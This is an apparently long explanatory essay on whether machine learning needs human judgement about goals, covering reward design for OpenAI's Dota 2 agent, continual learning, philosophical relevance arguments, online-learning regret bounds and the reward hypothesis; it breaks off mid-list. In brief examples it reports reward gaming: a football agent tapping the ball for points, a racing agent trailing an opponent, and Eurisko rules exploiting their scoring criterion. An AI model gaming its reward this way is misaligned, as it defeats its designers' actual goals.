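# Can machine learning do without human judgement about what matters? The evidence, including online and continual learning

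## What the claim says and where people enter machine learning

In machine learning, a system gets its behaviour from data or experience instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It is used in translation, recommendation, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In each of these, somebody decided at some stage what the system should get better at. Many researchers and philosophers think a person will always have to decide which goals matter and what a good result looks like, even if a machine can pursue those goals extremely well.

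People have wanted to take humans out of the process since the first computers. Alan Turing wrote in 1945 that removing the "human brake" would bring an enormous gain in speed. Mathewson (2024) quotes that line with approval in *The Reward Problem*, a Google DeepMind workshop paper, but concludes that the goals of learning machines still come from humans and will continue to. Whether that is right depends on exactly what the claim is and where in the process people make decisions.

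### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Take a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its parameters start out random, and so do its answers. Its builders pick a loss, a number that rises as the answers get worse. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

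θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The algorithm repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a fresh random batch of examples, because many rough steps get further than a few exact ones. *Machine learning as minimization of errors*, a textbook chapter, stresses that the resulting behaviour often surprises the programmer. The loss is no surprise, since the programmer chose it. The quantity that training pushes up or down is generally called the objective. It is a loss if training should reduce it and a reward if training should increase it.

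In supervised learning, people label every example with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers. Self-supervised learning needs no such labels because the system predicts a hidden part of the data from the rest, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe this as a "task generator" that turns a piece of raw data into an input and a target. They add that both the generator and the data typically take considerable human expertise to get right, so learning without labels still involves people.

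Reinforcement learning trains an agent to follow a policy, a rule for choosing actions. After each action, the agent receives a reward from its surroundings. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. In Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, the designer chooses both the reward and the discount factor. Murphy also warns about badly chosen rewards. For example, a football-playing agent that earns points for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly and never try to score.

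Some goals, such as being a helpful chatbot, are hard to write down as a formula, so developers use human feedback instead. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions as its reward. Mathewson notes that raters can be noisy, lazy and inconsistent, and the second model also evens out their judgements.

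### Learning once and learning on

Developers usually train a large model, freeze its parameters and release it. Nothing a user tells it afterwards changes those parameters. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* likens such a model to "a brilliant amnesiac".

In online learning, data arrive one piece at a time and the system updates after each, like a spam filter that adjusts every time its owner flags a message. In continual learning, the system keeps learning as its tasks or the world change, ideally without losing earlier abilities. Sources differ on how the two terms relate. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, treats online learning as the case of continual learning in which each update uses a single data point. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* uses "online" only for a data stream that belongs to one unchanging task.

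The distinction matters in practice because adapting quickly and remembering are separate skills. A system might update every second and retain nothing of what it knew last month. Cossu and Giannini (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, describe two research communities, one working on fast adaptation and the other on retention, and report experiments in which the methods of either community alone struggled to achieve both. A learner with limited computing power may have to keep adapting even in a stable environment, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026).

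A continual learner undergoes lasting updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. A chatbot that picks up a fact early in a conversation and loses it when the conversation ends does not qualify. An agent that writes lessons into a file and consults them the next week qualifies in a weak sense, even though its parameters never change. A company that replaces its model with a retrained one every few months has not built a continual learner, because the learning happens in the company's training runs rather than in the product.

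Continual learning removes the need for a person to decide when and how to update a system. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, contrasts periodic retraining with an agent that makes this decision itself. But the agent still receives a signal that measures how well it is doing, and something has to supply that signal. However long the system learns, its target can still be one that a person set at the start.

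### Five points of judgement

There are five places where people usually decide something about what matters.

1. Setting the objective: choosing the loss or reward.
2. Choosing the data or tasks: what the system sees, practises on or plays against.
3. Scoring outputs during learning: judging each answer or action as training goes along.
4. Selecting which results to keep: which trained versions, settings or discoveries survive.
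5. Revising the objective: changing the loss or reward after seeing what it produced.

The last is easy to overlook, since published papers tend to report only the final reward. Mathewson recounts how Sony's team, training an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress round the track. The agent learned to sit behind a fast opponent, where it could collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

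### A worked case: OpenAI's Dota 2 agent

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy the main building in the other side's base, called the ancient. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It learned by playing against itself, which makes it sound as if it needed no people. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system in enough detail to check whether that is true.

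They state the goal as maximising the chance of beating professional players. The objective was something else, a weighted sum of events in the game. A few of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Enemy ancient losing all its health | 5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
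| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |

The designers penalised kills because a kill also brings in a lot of gold and experience, and they thought the total reward was too high. They also made three adjustments. First, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Second, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so that late-game rewards would not outweigh early ones. Third, they mixed each hero's own reward ρ with the team average ρ̄, as (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where τ is a setting they named "team spirit". In *Dota Reward Function*, the OpenAI team member who posts as dfarhi (2018) credits the signals and weights, which are specified to as many as three decimal places, to "our local Dota experts".

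The data came from self-play, 80 per cent of it against the latest version of the agent and 20 per cent against older ones. People limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes, left out some items, and wrote fixed scripts for buying equipment. They also randomised the starting conditions to force variety. When they noticed all five heroes crowding into a single lane of the map, they began assigning heroes to lanes and penalising those that strayed. A later comparison suggested that the lane rule had done little good.

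In the training games, a program did the scoring instead of people. It computed the reward from the state of the game, at a volume that no panel of raters could have matched.

People were involved again in selecting results. Over ten months the team performed more than twenty "surgeries", operations that carried the trained network over into a changed design or a new version of the game, and abandoned others that failed. They also tried out training settings on the live run, keeping some and reversing others. A second agent, trained from scratch with the final design and a simplified schedule, beat the original in over 98 per cent of games using about a fifth of the computing. Some of that gain may come from the clean start, but Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained the second agent without the lessons of the first run. Human selection was not always wise, though. They list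 one episode of frantic adjustment just before a tournament under "Bloopers", and conclude that automated systems should do this job in future.

The researchers describe only minor tweaks to the objective, and the reward lists from 2018 and 2019 support this. The values for buildings match, while the later list adds a penalty for losing the courier that carries a team's items. The bigger changes were to settings that alter what the reward means. Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over the run, and the horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards count, rose from 60 seconds to 840.

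All this effort went into a weighted reward that was an imperfect proxy for winning. While tracking down a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. The team believes training missed this improvement because the weighted reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose.

So how much did the experts' weights matter? OpenAI tested this twice, on different versions of the game. In the earlier test, which OpenAI (2018) reported in a progress post, an agent for the one-against-one game received a reward only for winning or losing. It trained about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while in the middle, and reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale of playing strength, against 90 for the best agent with the full reward. That was still the level of a semi-professional. The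 later test used the five-against-five game, where the ratings are not comparable with the earlier ones. Random play scores 0 there, and a gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80 per cent of the time. With only wins and losses to learn from, the agent reached 155, while a program that the team had scripted by hand stood at about 100. It again learned much more slowly than with the full reward, and its opening play looked weak. (The two tests are easy to mix up. Mathewson quotes the first as if it came from the paper on the second.)

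The version that beat the champions was rated 254, but it used far more computing power, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure how much the expert weights helped. The tests do show that most of the hand-made reward served to speed up learning. An agent could learn that gold and towers are useful from whether it won, but it could not discover that winning was the goal. People also had to extend the horizon to an hour for the second test, so that a result at the end of the game could influence moves near the beginning.

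### Three claims under one name

"Machines need human judgement" can mean at least three things, and the Dota case bears on each differently.

The origin claim is that every goal a machine pursues traces back to a human choice. Mathewson holds this about rewards. Jaeger and colleagues defend a related philosophical claim, that algorithms, unlike living things, cannot work out for themselves what is relevant. The supervision claim is that people must keep judging outputs while the machine learns. Mathewson leans towards it in calling for far more data on human preferences. Dupoux and colleagues accept something close to it as a description of today's systems, whose learning they call "outsourced" to experts, but they want to change that. Silver and Sutton reject it and want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions. The standard claim is that human standards settle whether a result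 is good, no matter who or what does the checking. Mathewson holds this too, saying that even if machines came to generate their own rewards, humans would remain the "ultimate subjective assessor" of the resulting behaviour.

The win-or-lose experiments count against the supervision claim, at least for games, because the programs learned to play well without anyone rating their moves. They don't count against the origin claim, because OpenAI's staff chose winning as the goal and the game's makers had already defined what winning is. Even Go, where the reward is just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, required a human decision. Rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the builders of the Go program AlphaGo had to pick one that a computer could apply. The experiments don't count against the standard claim either, because success was measured by beating human champions at a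 game that humans care about.

Evidence can weaken either the origin claim or the standard claim without weakening the other. Suppose a search process modelled on evolution produced a reward function that no one designed or foresaw. That would weaken the origin claim, but people might still be the only judges of whether the resulting behaviour was worth having. Or suppose a mathematician asks a machine to prove a particular theorem. The goal is entirely human, but a proof-checking program can determine whether the proof is valid without relying on anyone's taste. The standard claim is much harder to weaken when the question is whether the theorem was worth proving.

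If any causal link to a person is enough to satisfy the origin claim, no experiment could count against it, because people build every machine. To be testable, the claim has to be about the content of the goal, specifically whether a person chose that goal or only built the system that arrived at it.

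## Philosophical arguments that machines cannot decide what matters

OpenAI's staff chose winning as the Dota agent's goal, but one example can't prove that every machine needs someone to choose for it. Some philosophers and biologists argue for the general claim, on the grounds that a computer program, by its nature, could never work out for itself what matters, however people train it.

### Dreyfus and Haugeland

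The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI programs of the time worked from facts and rules that people had typed in. Dreyfus argued that a program can't tell from a store of facts which ones are relevant to its situation, and that adding rules for selecting them doesn't solve the problem, because the program must then determine when those rules apply. In his view, people manage because their bodies, needs and culture make some things stand out. John Haugeland, another philosopher, said the trouble with AI is that computers don't "give a damn".

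If Dreyfus was right, relevance always means relevance to creatures with concerns like ours. That would support the standard claim more than the other two, but it wouldn't show that people have to rate a machine's outputs one by one. His case was also easier to make in 1972, because programmers then wrote down most of the categories their programs used. Today the argument has to cover machines that learn.

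### The relevance argument

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offer one that covers every algorithm and every living thing, bacteria included. It runs roughly like this:

1. Living things inhabit a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems arrive with a clear statement of what would solve them.
2. An organism therefore has to find out which features of its situation matter before it can solve anything. This is what "relevance realization" means.
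3. An algorithm works in a "small world". Its programmer has fixed, openly or by implication, what exists there and what counts as a solution.
4. No set of formal rules can fully capture the step from the large world to a small one.
5. What is relevant depends on what the organism wants, and only something that has to work to stay alive truly wants anything.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms can decide what matters and algorithms can't. They define an algorithm as any finite procedure that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could run. That includes neural networks and, they add, unsupervised learning.

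They give several reasons for step 4. Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to matter. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, had already argued this about the uses of objects. A coin, for example, can pay for coffee, turn a screw or settle an argument, and the list has no natural end. Relevant things also share no common property that a program could test for. Deciding what is relevant also leads to a regress. Before a robot can search for a way out of a burning building, it has to determine which things to consider. That is another search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because the robot first has to identify which rule suits the situation.

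The regress is a good argument against a machine that has to work out what is relevant by reasoning from nothing. It would apply to organisms too if they worked that way, but Jaeger and colleagues say they don't. A bacterium swims towards sugar because many generations of trial and error left it with that habit. The regress stops at something that nobody reasoned out, and training can stop it in a similar way. Training changes a network's parameters until some features of the input affect the output and others hardly do, so the network doesn't need a list of relevant features. The learner still needs some starting bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise, but that bias need not be a person's judgement about what matters.

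The point about lists is also weaker than it seems, because a finite grammar can produce sentences that nobody has listed, and a program may likewise find a use for a coin that its programmer never thought of. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably reply that the grammar still sets the bounds in advance, whereas evolution has no bounds that anyone could state beforehand. That may be true of evolution over a billion years, but it is harder to see why getting out of a burning building would require a process without such bounds.

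### Categories that nobody wrote

Step 3 looks most doubtful when the machine has learned its categories from data. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter disputes the claim that a machine's actions don't come from the history of its own internal organisation. A language model, the commenter says, has gigabytes of such history in the weights it learned during training. The comment is dismissive, and having a memory isn't the same as having something at stake. But no programmer wrote those weights, and nobody told the Dota agent trained only on wins and losses that gold and towers were worth having.

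Engineers have built part of relevance realization into software. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) give a language model a question and a collection of documents too large to read at once. The model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then summarises each one again after seeing the summaries of all the others. It then designs its own tables or some other structure, fills them in, and writes code to find the answer.

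One test question was how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. The source documents were the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings that make up Bram Stoker's novel. One cutting describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and its importance becomes clear only from the ship's log, where the captain writes that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The new system found all 13 victims, and nine rival systems failed. On two sets of harder, more practical questions, it scored about 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the strongest rival.

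That is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that algorithms can't find out what is relevant. Nobody told the model that the corpse mattered or designed its tables. But people supplied the documents and the question, and because the question was about killings, the question itself indicated much of what to look for. People also set the objective, and the model chose data only by sorting through what they gave it.

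Jaeger and colleagues could fairly say that the system works in a small world, but they could say the same of any system. Step 3 allows the programmer to have defined the problem implicitly. If that includes whatever a trained network turns out to do, no result could count against step 3.

### Replies from computationalists

Step 4 draws on an older conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In a living cell, every component that makes something is itself made by other components of that cell. For instance, enzymes build molecules, and the cell's machinery builds the enzymes. Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely capture such a loop.

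Mossio, Longo and Stewart disputed this in a 2009 paper, *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, whose title uses Rosen's name for the loop. They wrote the loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute. Jaeger and colleagues cite the paper but still rely on Rosen.

In *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) agree with Jaeger's group that a Turing machine can't represent life, but think a network of simple machines passing messages to one another can. They think the group's idea of computation was too narrow.

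This compromise is unconvincing. One ordinary computer can simulate any finite network of machines that follow computable rules, by keeping track of each in turn. The network could do more than that computer only if it included something uncomputable, and the only candidates in the rules López-Díaz and colleagues set out are some random choices, which a computer can imitate. So either an ordinary computer can also capture the organisation of a cell, or their network doesn't capture it and they haven't answered Rosen.

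The biologist Michael Levin disputes the division between living things and machines. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he argues that formal models don't fully describe computers and materials either. If so, the incompleteness of such models doesn't set life apart. He also complains that people who deny that organisms are machines rarely specify whether they mean the machines of the last century or anything engineers might ever build. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) reject both the picture of cells as mindless mechanisms and the sharp split between machine and mind.

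Jaeger's argument applies to algorithms, not to everything artificial. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he denied that artificial "agents" are, or ever will be, proper agents. But in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he accepted that someone might one day build a device with judgement of its own. It would need hardware that maintains and remakes itself, and a radically different design from today's computers.

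Even if all these replies fail, the conclusion does not follow from step 4, because a machine may not have to capture everything about how people find out what matters to do the job well. Jaeger and colleagues describe their argument as one about incompleteness and allow that algorithms can imitate parts of the process. A simulated storm does not produce rain, but a simulated chess move is a real chess move, and picking out the clause that matters in a contract seems closer to the chess move.

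If the relevance argument succeeded, it would establish the origin claim for every algorithm, because a person would always have had to supply the frame in which a goal made sense. It would not support the supervision claim, because it does not imply that anyone must watch the training.

### The argument from precarious life

Step 5 does not depend on the other steps. An organism must constantly take in energy and rebuild its parts, or it dies. Some things around it therefore help it survive and others harm it, and Jaeger and colleagues think this is the origin of good and bad. A program runs when someone starts it, and is no better or worse off for succeeding. It may sort the relevant from the irrelevant for its users, but nothing is relevant to the program itself.

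This does rule out some overly easy ways of attributing goals to machines. If having a goal only means tending towards some state, a pendulum has one, because it tends to hang straight down. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, raises this objection to several popular definitions. It also criticises enactivism, the tradition closest to Jaeger's, for being comparatively weak on formal detail.

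One reply is that human goals come from outside too. People don't choose to like sugar or fear heights. Those tendencies come largely from evolution, and many others come from parents, teachers and friends. If goals with an outside origin didn't count as a person's own, people would have hardly any goals of their own. So an outside origin alone can't show that a machine's goals are not its own.

In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger argues that machines can't judge because their values have to come from outside, but soon afterwards says that a bacterium can tell sugar from poison as a result of evolution. On this account, the difference is that the bacterium must now work to stay in existence and the computer needn't. Jaeger and colleagues add that natural selection could only begin among things that already maintained themselves, so evolution can't have supplied their most basic goal,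 staying in existence, from outside.

That answer is coherent, but it changes the argument, which no longer depends on whether a goal came from outside, only on whether a real goal requires something to be at stake for whoever has it. Humans are a difficult case for that requirement, because they care about prime numbers, football and strangers who will live centuries from now, and some give up their lives for a cause. Jaeger and colleagues see human thought as an elaboration of the agency found in simple organisms, but they don't explain how staying alive leads to an interest in number theory. If upbringing can lead people to care about such things, survival doesn't settle what they end up caring about, and it is unclear why a goal must start from survival at all.

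Evolution has no intentions, whereas engineers choose a reward on purpose and change it if they dislike the result, so the origin claim may well be true of the machines people build now. The reply from evolution removes only one reason for thinking that the claim must be true of every machine. Experiments with evolved and learned reward functions can test whether there are exceptions.

Even if the argument from precarious life succeeded, it would show that nothing is good or bad for present-day machines and that any standard for judging their results must belong to something alive. That is close to the standard claim but weaker, because bacteria are alive too, and a further argument would be needed to show that the standard must be human. A machine that maintained itself, which Jaeger thinks is possible, would also have its own standards, and these might not suit anyone else.

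### Inventing a useful concept

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) ask whether a machine can invent new concepts and tell which ones are worth keeping. Their argument doesn't rely on the idea of life, and they don't say that machines can't do this. They rank AI systems on a four-level scale of innovation and, as of July 2026, find no general system that clearly belongs on the top level.

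Number, entropy and gene were once new concepts, and each let people state problems they couldn't state before. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing such concepts the vocabulary gap. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics, and ask whether it would come up with the idea of number and keep it for later use. They say no current system does this, but they report no experiment.

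They set two conditions for a useful new concept, π. Let ℓ(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a machine can find within a fixed search budget, and let ℓ′(f) be the same once π is available. If the machine finds no solution within the budget, the length counts as infinite. The first condition is that π pays for itself over a family of tasks:

ℓ(π) + Σℓ′(f) < Σℓ(f)

Here ℓ(π) is how much it takes to define the concept. The other condition is that π makes some previously infeasible tasks feasible.

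For example, suppose a notation for tunes uses one symbol per note, and a program can't find any score longer than 35 symbols. Each of four tunes repeats the same ten-note phrase a different number of times. The new concept is "refrain", a single symbol that stands for the phrase and takes ten symbols to define.

| Tune | Length without refrain | Length with refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase once | 10 | 1 |
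| Phrase twice | 20 | 2 |
| Phrase three times | 30 | 3 |
| Phrase five times | Out of reach (needs 50) | 5 |

For the shortest tune alone, the refrain adds one symbol, since 10 + 1 = 11 symbols replace 10. Over the three shortest tunes it saves 44 symbols, because 10 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 16 symbols replace 60. It also makes the longest tune reachable.

I left the longest tune out of that sum because its old length counts as infinite.

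Including it would make the old total infinite, so any refrain that made the new total finite would satisfy the inequality. If a tune stayed out of reach even with the refrain, both totals would be infinite, and the refrain would fail however useful it was for other tunes. Taken literally, the inequality measures savings only on tasks that the machine could already do.

Somebody also has to choose the tunes. The refrain is worthless for a family that contains only the shortest tune but valuable for a family of all four, and neither condition determines which family to use. Choosing the data or tasks is one of the five points of judgement, and the formula takes that choice as given.

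### The verifier gap

If only the shortest tune exists when someone proposes the refrain, the refrain fails the test. If the composer has already planned the other tunes, the remedy is to wait. New drugs pose a similar problem, because doctors know what it would mean for a drug to work, but clinical trials take years. Cao and Yang treat this as a problem of slow and costly checking. A machine can use a cheaper stand-in test and correct that test when real results arrive.

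The harder form of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap arises when no evaluator that exists at the time could see an idea's value, because the idea changes what people go on to do and how they judge it. Until people have the concept of a refrain, for example, they cannot ask for a rondo, a piece with a refrain that keeps returning, or judge whether one rondo handles its returns better than another. Cao and Yang give entropy and the gene as real examples. The value of these concepts became clear through later theories, experiments and technologies that they had helped to make possible, and waiting for such results does not help if the machine keeps applying the old test.

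Two systems are partial exceptions. DreamCoder, which writes programs, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into functions that it reuses on later tasks, much like the refrain. People still supply the tasks and the test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further in one respect, since its evaluator changes along with the programs it evaluates.

Two older systems give reason to be cautious about such results. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from 1983, could revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of those rules exploited the criterion used to score them. Lenat's earlier program AM had seemed to invent mathematical concepts, but he later concluded that much of this came from the way he had chosen to encode mathematics, in which random changes often produced something meaningful.

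People face the verifier gap too. When the concept of entropy was new, nobody could have known how valuable it would be. Cao and Yang think science partly gets round this by letting many researchers follow their curiosity and finding out later which ideas proved useful. A large population of AI agents could in principle do the same, and they suggest something like it. So the gap is no reason to think people have foresight that machines lack. People's advantage is that afterwards they keep using the concept or drop it, and can change their minds about what they wanted from it.

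If Cao and Yang are right, people still have to do some judging in open-ended work, mainly selecting which new ideas to keep and revising the objective. That supports a limited form of the supervision claim, and only until someone builds a system that can do both. It doesn't establish the origin claim, because a machine might arrive at a concept no person chose and still be unable to tell whether to keep it. It doesn't establish the standard claim either, though it complicates that claim, because an idea may have helped create the human standard that finally vindicates it.

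## Formal theory of what a learner must be given

Cao and Yang's test for a useful concept works only after somebody has chosen the tasks. Mathematical theories of learning similarly prove that a learner will do well once certain conditions are met. Their theorems therefore specify fairly exactly what a learner needs from outside, but they are much less informative about who or what has to supply it.

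### Learning from experts

Online learning theory assumes very little about the world. In its standard setting, prediction with expert advice, a learner consults N "experts" over T rounds. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules. In each round, every expert makes a recommendation, the learner acts on the recommendations, and then the learner sees its own loss and each expert's. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, points out that this framework drops the usual assumption that data come from a probability distribution. The data can be any sequence, even one that an opponent picks to mislead the learner.

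No learner can guarantee a low loss against such an opponent, so the theory measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight.

The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised, handles yes-or-no predictions. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner sides with whichever answer has more weight behind it, and then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the learner's number of mistakes M satisfies

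M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂N)

The proof tracks the experts' total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. The best expert, after m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't be more than the total, and solving for M gives the bound. With 16 experts, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most 33.

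That is a good guarantee if some expert is nearly always right. If the best expert is wrong 40 per cent of the time, though, the bound allows the learner to be wrong about 96 per cent of the time. Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, gets round this by choosing at random. It follows each expert with a probability proportional to that expert's weight. After expert i suffers a loss ℓᵢ, which can be any number from 0 to 1, Hedge updates the weight:

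wᵢ ← wᵢ × e^(−ηℓᵢ)

The setting η controls how sharply Hedge reacts. A similar argument about the total weight shows that the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes Hedge slow to find the good experts, and a large η makes it overreact to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047 and the regret is at most about 118, or roughly 0.012 per round. Doubling the number of experts to 32 raises the bound only to about 132.

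### Changing the loss

Suppose a news site has 16 rules for picking its top story and uses Hedge to choose among them over 10,000 visits. The loss is 0 if the visitor clicks and 1 if not. Suppose also that the site can work out afterwards how every rule's story would have done. (A real site can observe only the result for the story it showed. It could use a variant of Hedge called Exp3, whose bound here is about 940.) Two of the rules perform as follows, and the other 14 do worse than both on each measure.

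| Rule | Total loss by clicks | Total loss by reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensational headline | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Most detailed report | 7,500 | 4,000 |

The headline rule is best when measured by clicks, and Hedge's expected loss is then at most 6,118. If the difference between the two rules is steady, the detailed-report rule has less than a thousandth of the headline rule's weight after 1,000 visits.

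Now the site asks visitors to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1 and uses 1 minus the rating as the loss. The guarantee is still 118, but Hedge now settles on detailed reports, with an expected loss of at most 4,118. Had the site kept learning from clicks, Hedge would still have met its guarantee on clicks, but its loss measured by satisfaction would have been about 7,000.

The proof requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1, so it holds whether or not clicks are worth pursuing. That question is a real problem for deployed systems, and the site cannot use Hedge to settle it by adding "clicks" and "satisfaction" as two more experts, because Hedge would need another loss to score them.

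Of the five points of judgement, Hedge automates choosing which results to keep, and does it well without supervision. It does not set the objective or choose the 16 rules. If all the rules are bad, the site can have almost no regret and still show terrible stories.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem is the usual reason for thinking that no learner can find the right pattern in all kinds of data without experts or some other head start. It states that, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on examples it hasn't seen.

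Suppose a learner is given the correct label, edible or poisonous, for five of eight kinds of mushroom. The other three can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right in one of these cases, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. The average over the eight cases is 1.5 out of 3, whether the predictions come from a sophisticated algorithm, a coin toss or a program that always predicts the opposite of the sophisticated algorithm.

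Jesse Dunietz, writing in Nautilus, illustrates the difficulty with a number puzzle. If 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21, what do 8 and 11 give? One person multiplies the first number by one more than the second and gets 96. Another adds both numbers to the previous answer and gets 40. Both rules fit all three examples. Dunietz concludes from this and from Wolpert's theorem that people will be guiding machine learning for many years.

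The theorem doesn't support that forecast, because it applies to human learners too. Wolpert's average treats every way of labelling the mushrooms as equally likely, so the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones. Under that assumption, a human expert's guesses about the last three would also be right half the time, and asking the expert would be useless. Sterkenburg calls the assumption "question-begging", since it amounts to assuming from the start that the world can't be learned.

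A weaker result, which doesn't need the average, is that for any learning algorithm there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others, and it does well only where that bias suits the world. The bias can come from evolution, as with the bacterium that swims towards sugar, or from training on earlier tasks. Hedge needs a suitable bias too, because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as its best expert. If a coin flip decides every label, the best expert will also be wrong about half the time.

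### Which design choices rest on evidence

Some philosophers conclude instead that values must fill the gap between data and prediction. Ravit Dotan argues that, without assumptions, we can't use accuracy to choose between hypotheses. Other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, would need to be justified by accuracy, so moral, social or practical values are natural candidates for guiding the choice. Gabbrielle Johnson argues more broadly that scientific values can't be cleanly separated from social ones, in science or in machine learning.

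Sterkenburg thinks both are too hasty, because beliefs about the subject can fill much of the gap. One example is the neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The table follows Sterkenburg's account of their choices.

| Choice | Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect small local features, with the same detectors across the whole image | A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others | Evidence |
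| Use few adjustable parameters | Learning theory links simpler classes of model to more reliable generalisation | Evidence |
| Minimise squared error instead of counting mistakes | Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly | Convenience |
| Train on digits from mail passing through Buffalo, New York | These seemed representative enough for the purpose | Partly values |
| Build a digit reader at all | It would be of practical use | Values |

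Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value. It seems better not to count it when asking who decides what matters. Nobody wants a low squared error for its own sake, and LeCun's team would presumably have dropped squared error for anything that made their system read digits better.

Disputes over fairness show the line between evidence and values more clearly. COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was criticized because its rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between groups. Later work found that it met another standard, under which people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Except in trivial cases, no system can meet both this standard and equal error rates. Evidence can show that the two standards conflict and which one COMPAS meets, but more data on defendants won't show which one a court should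 want.

Sterkenburg also concedes that the stages overlap in practice. LeCun's team chose their loss partly to suit the training method, even though choosing a loss seems to be part of stating the problem. So an engineer can change what a system aims at while apparently solving a technical difficulty. This supports the idea that people make value judgements throughout today's machine learning, but it doesn't show that a learner needs a person for the parts that rest on evidence.

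### The reward hypothesis

Hedge receives a new loss in every round. A reinforcement learner must also handle actions whose consequences arrive much later. In his reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If he is right, choosing the reward fully specifies the goal.

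Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. A suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. If both are true, the two are tied.
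- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

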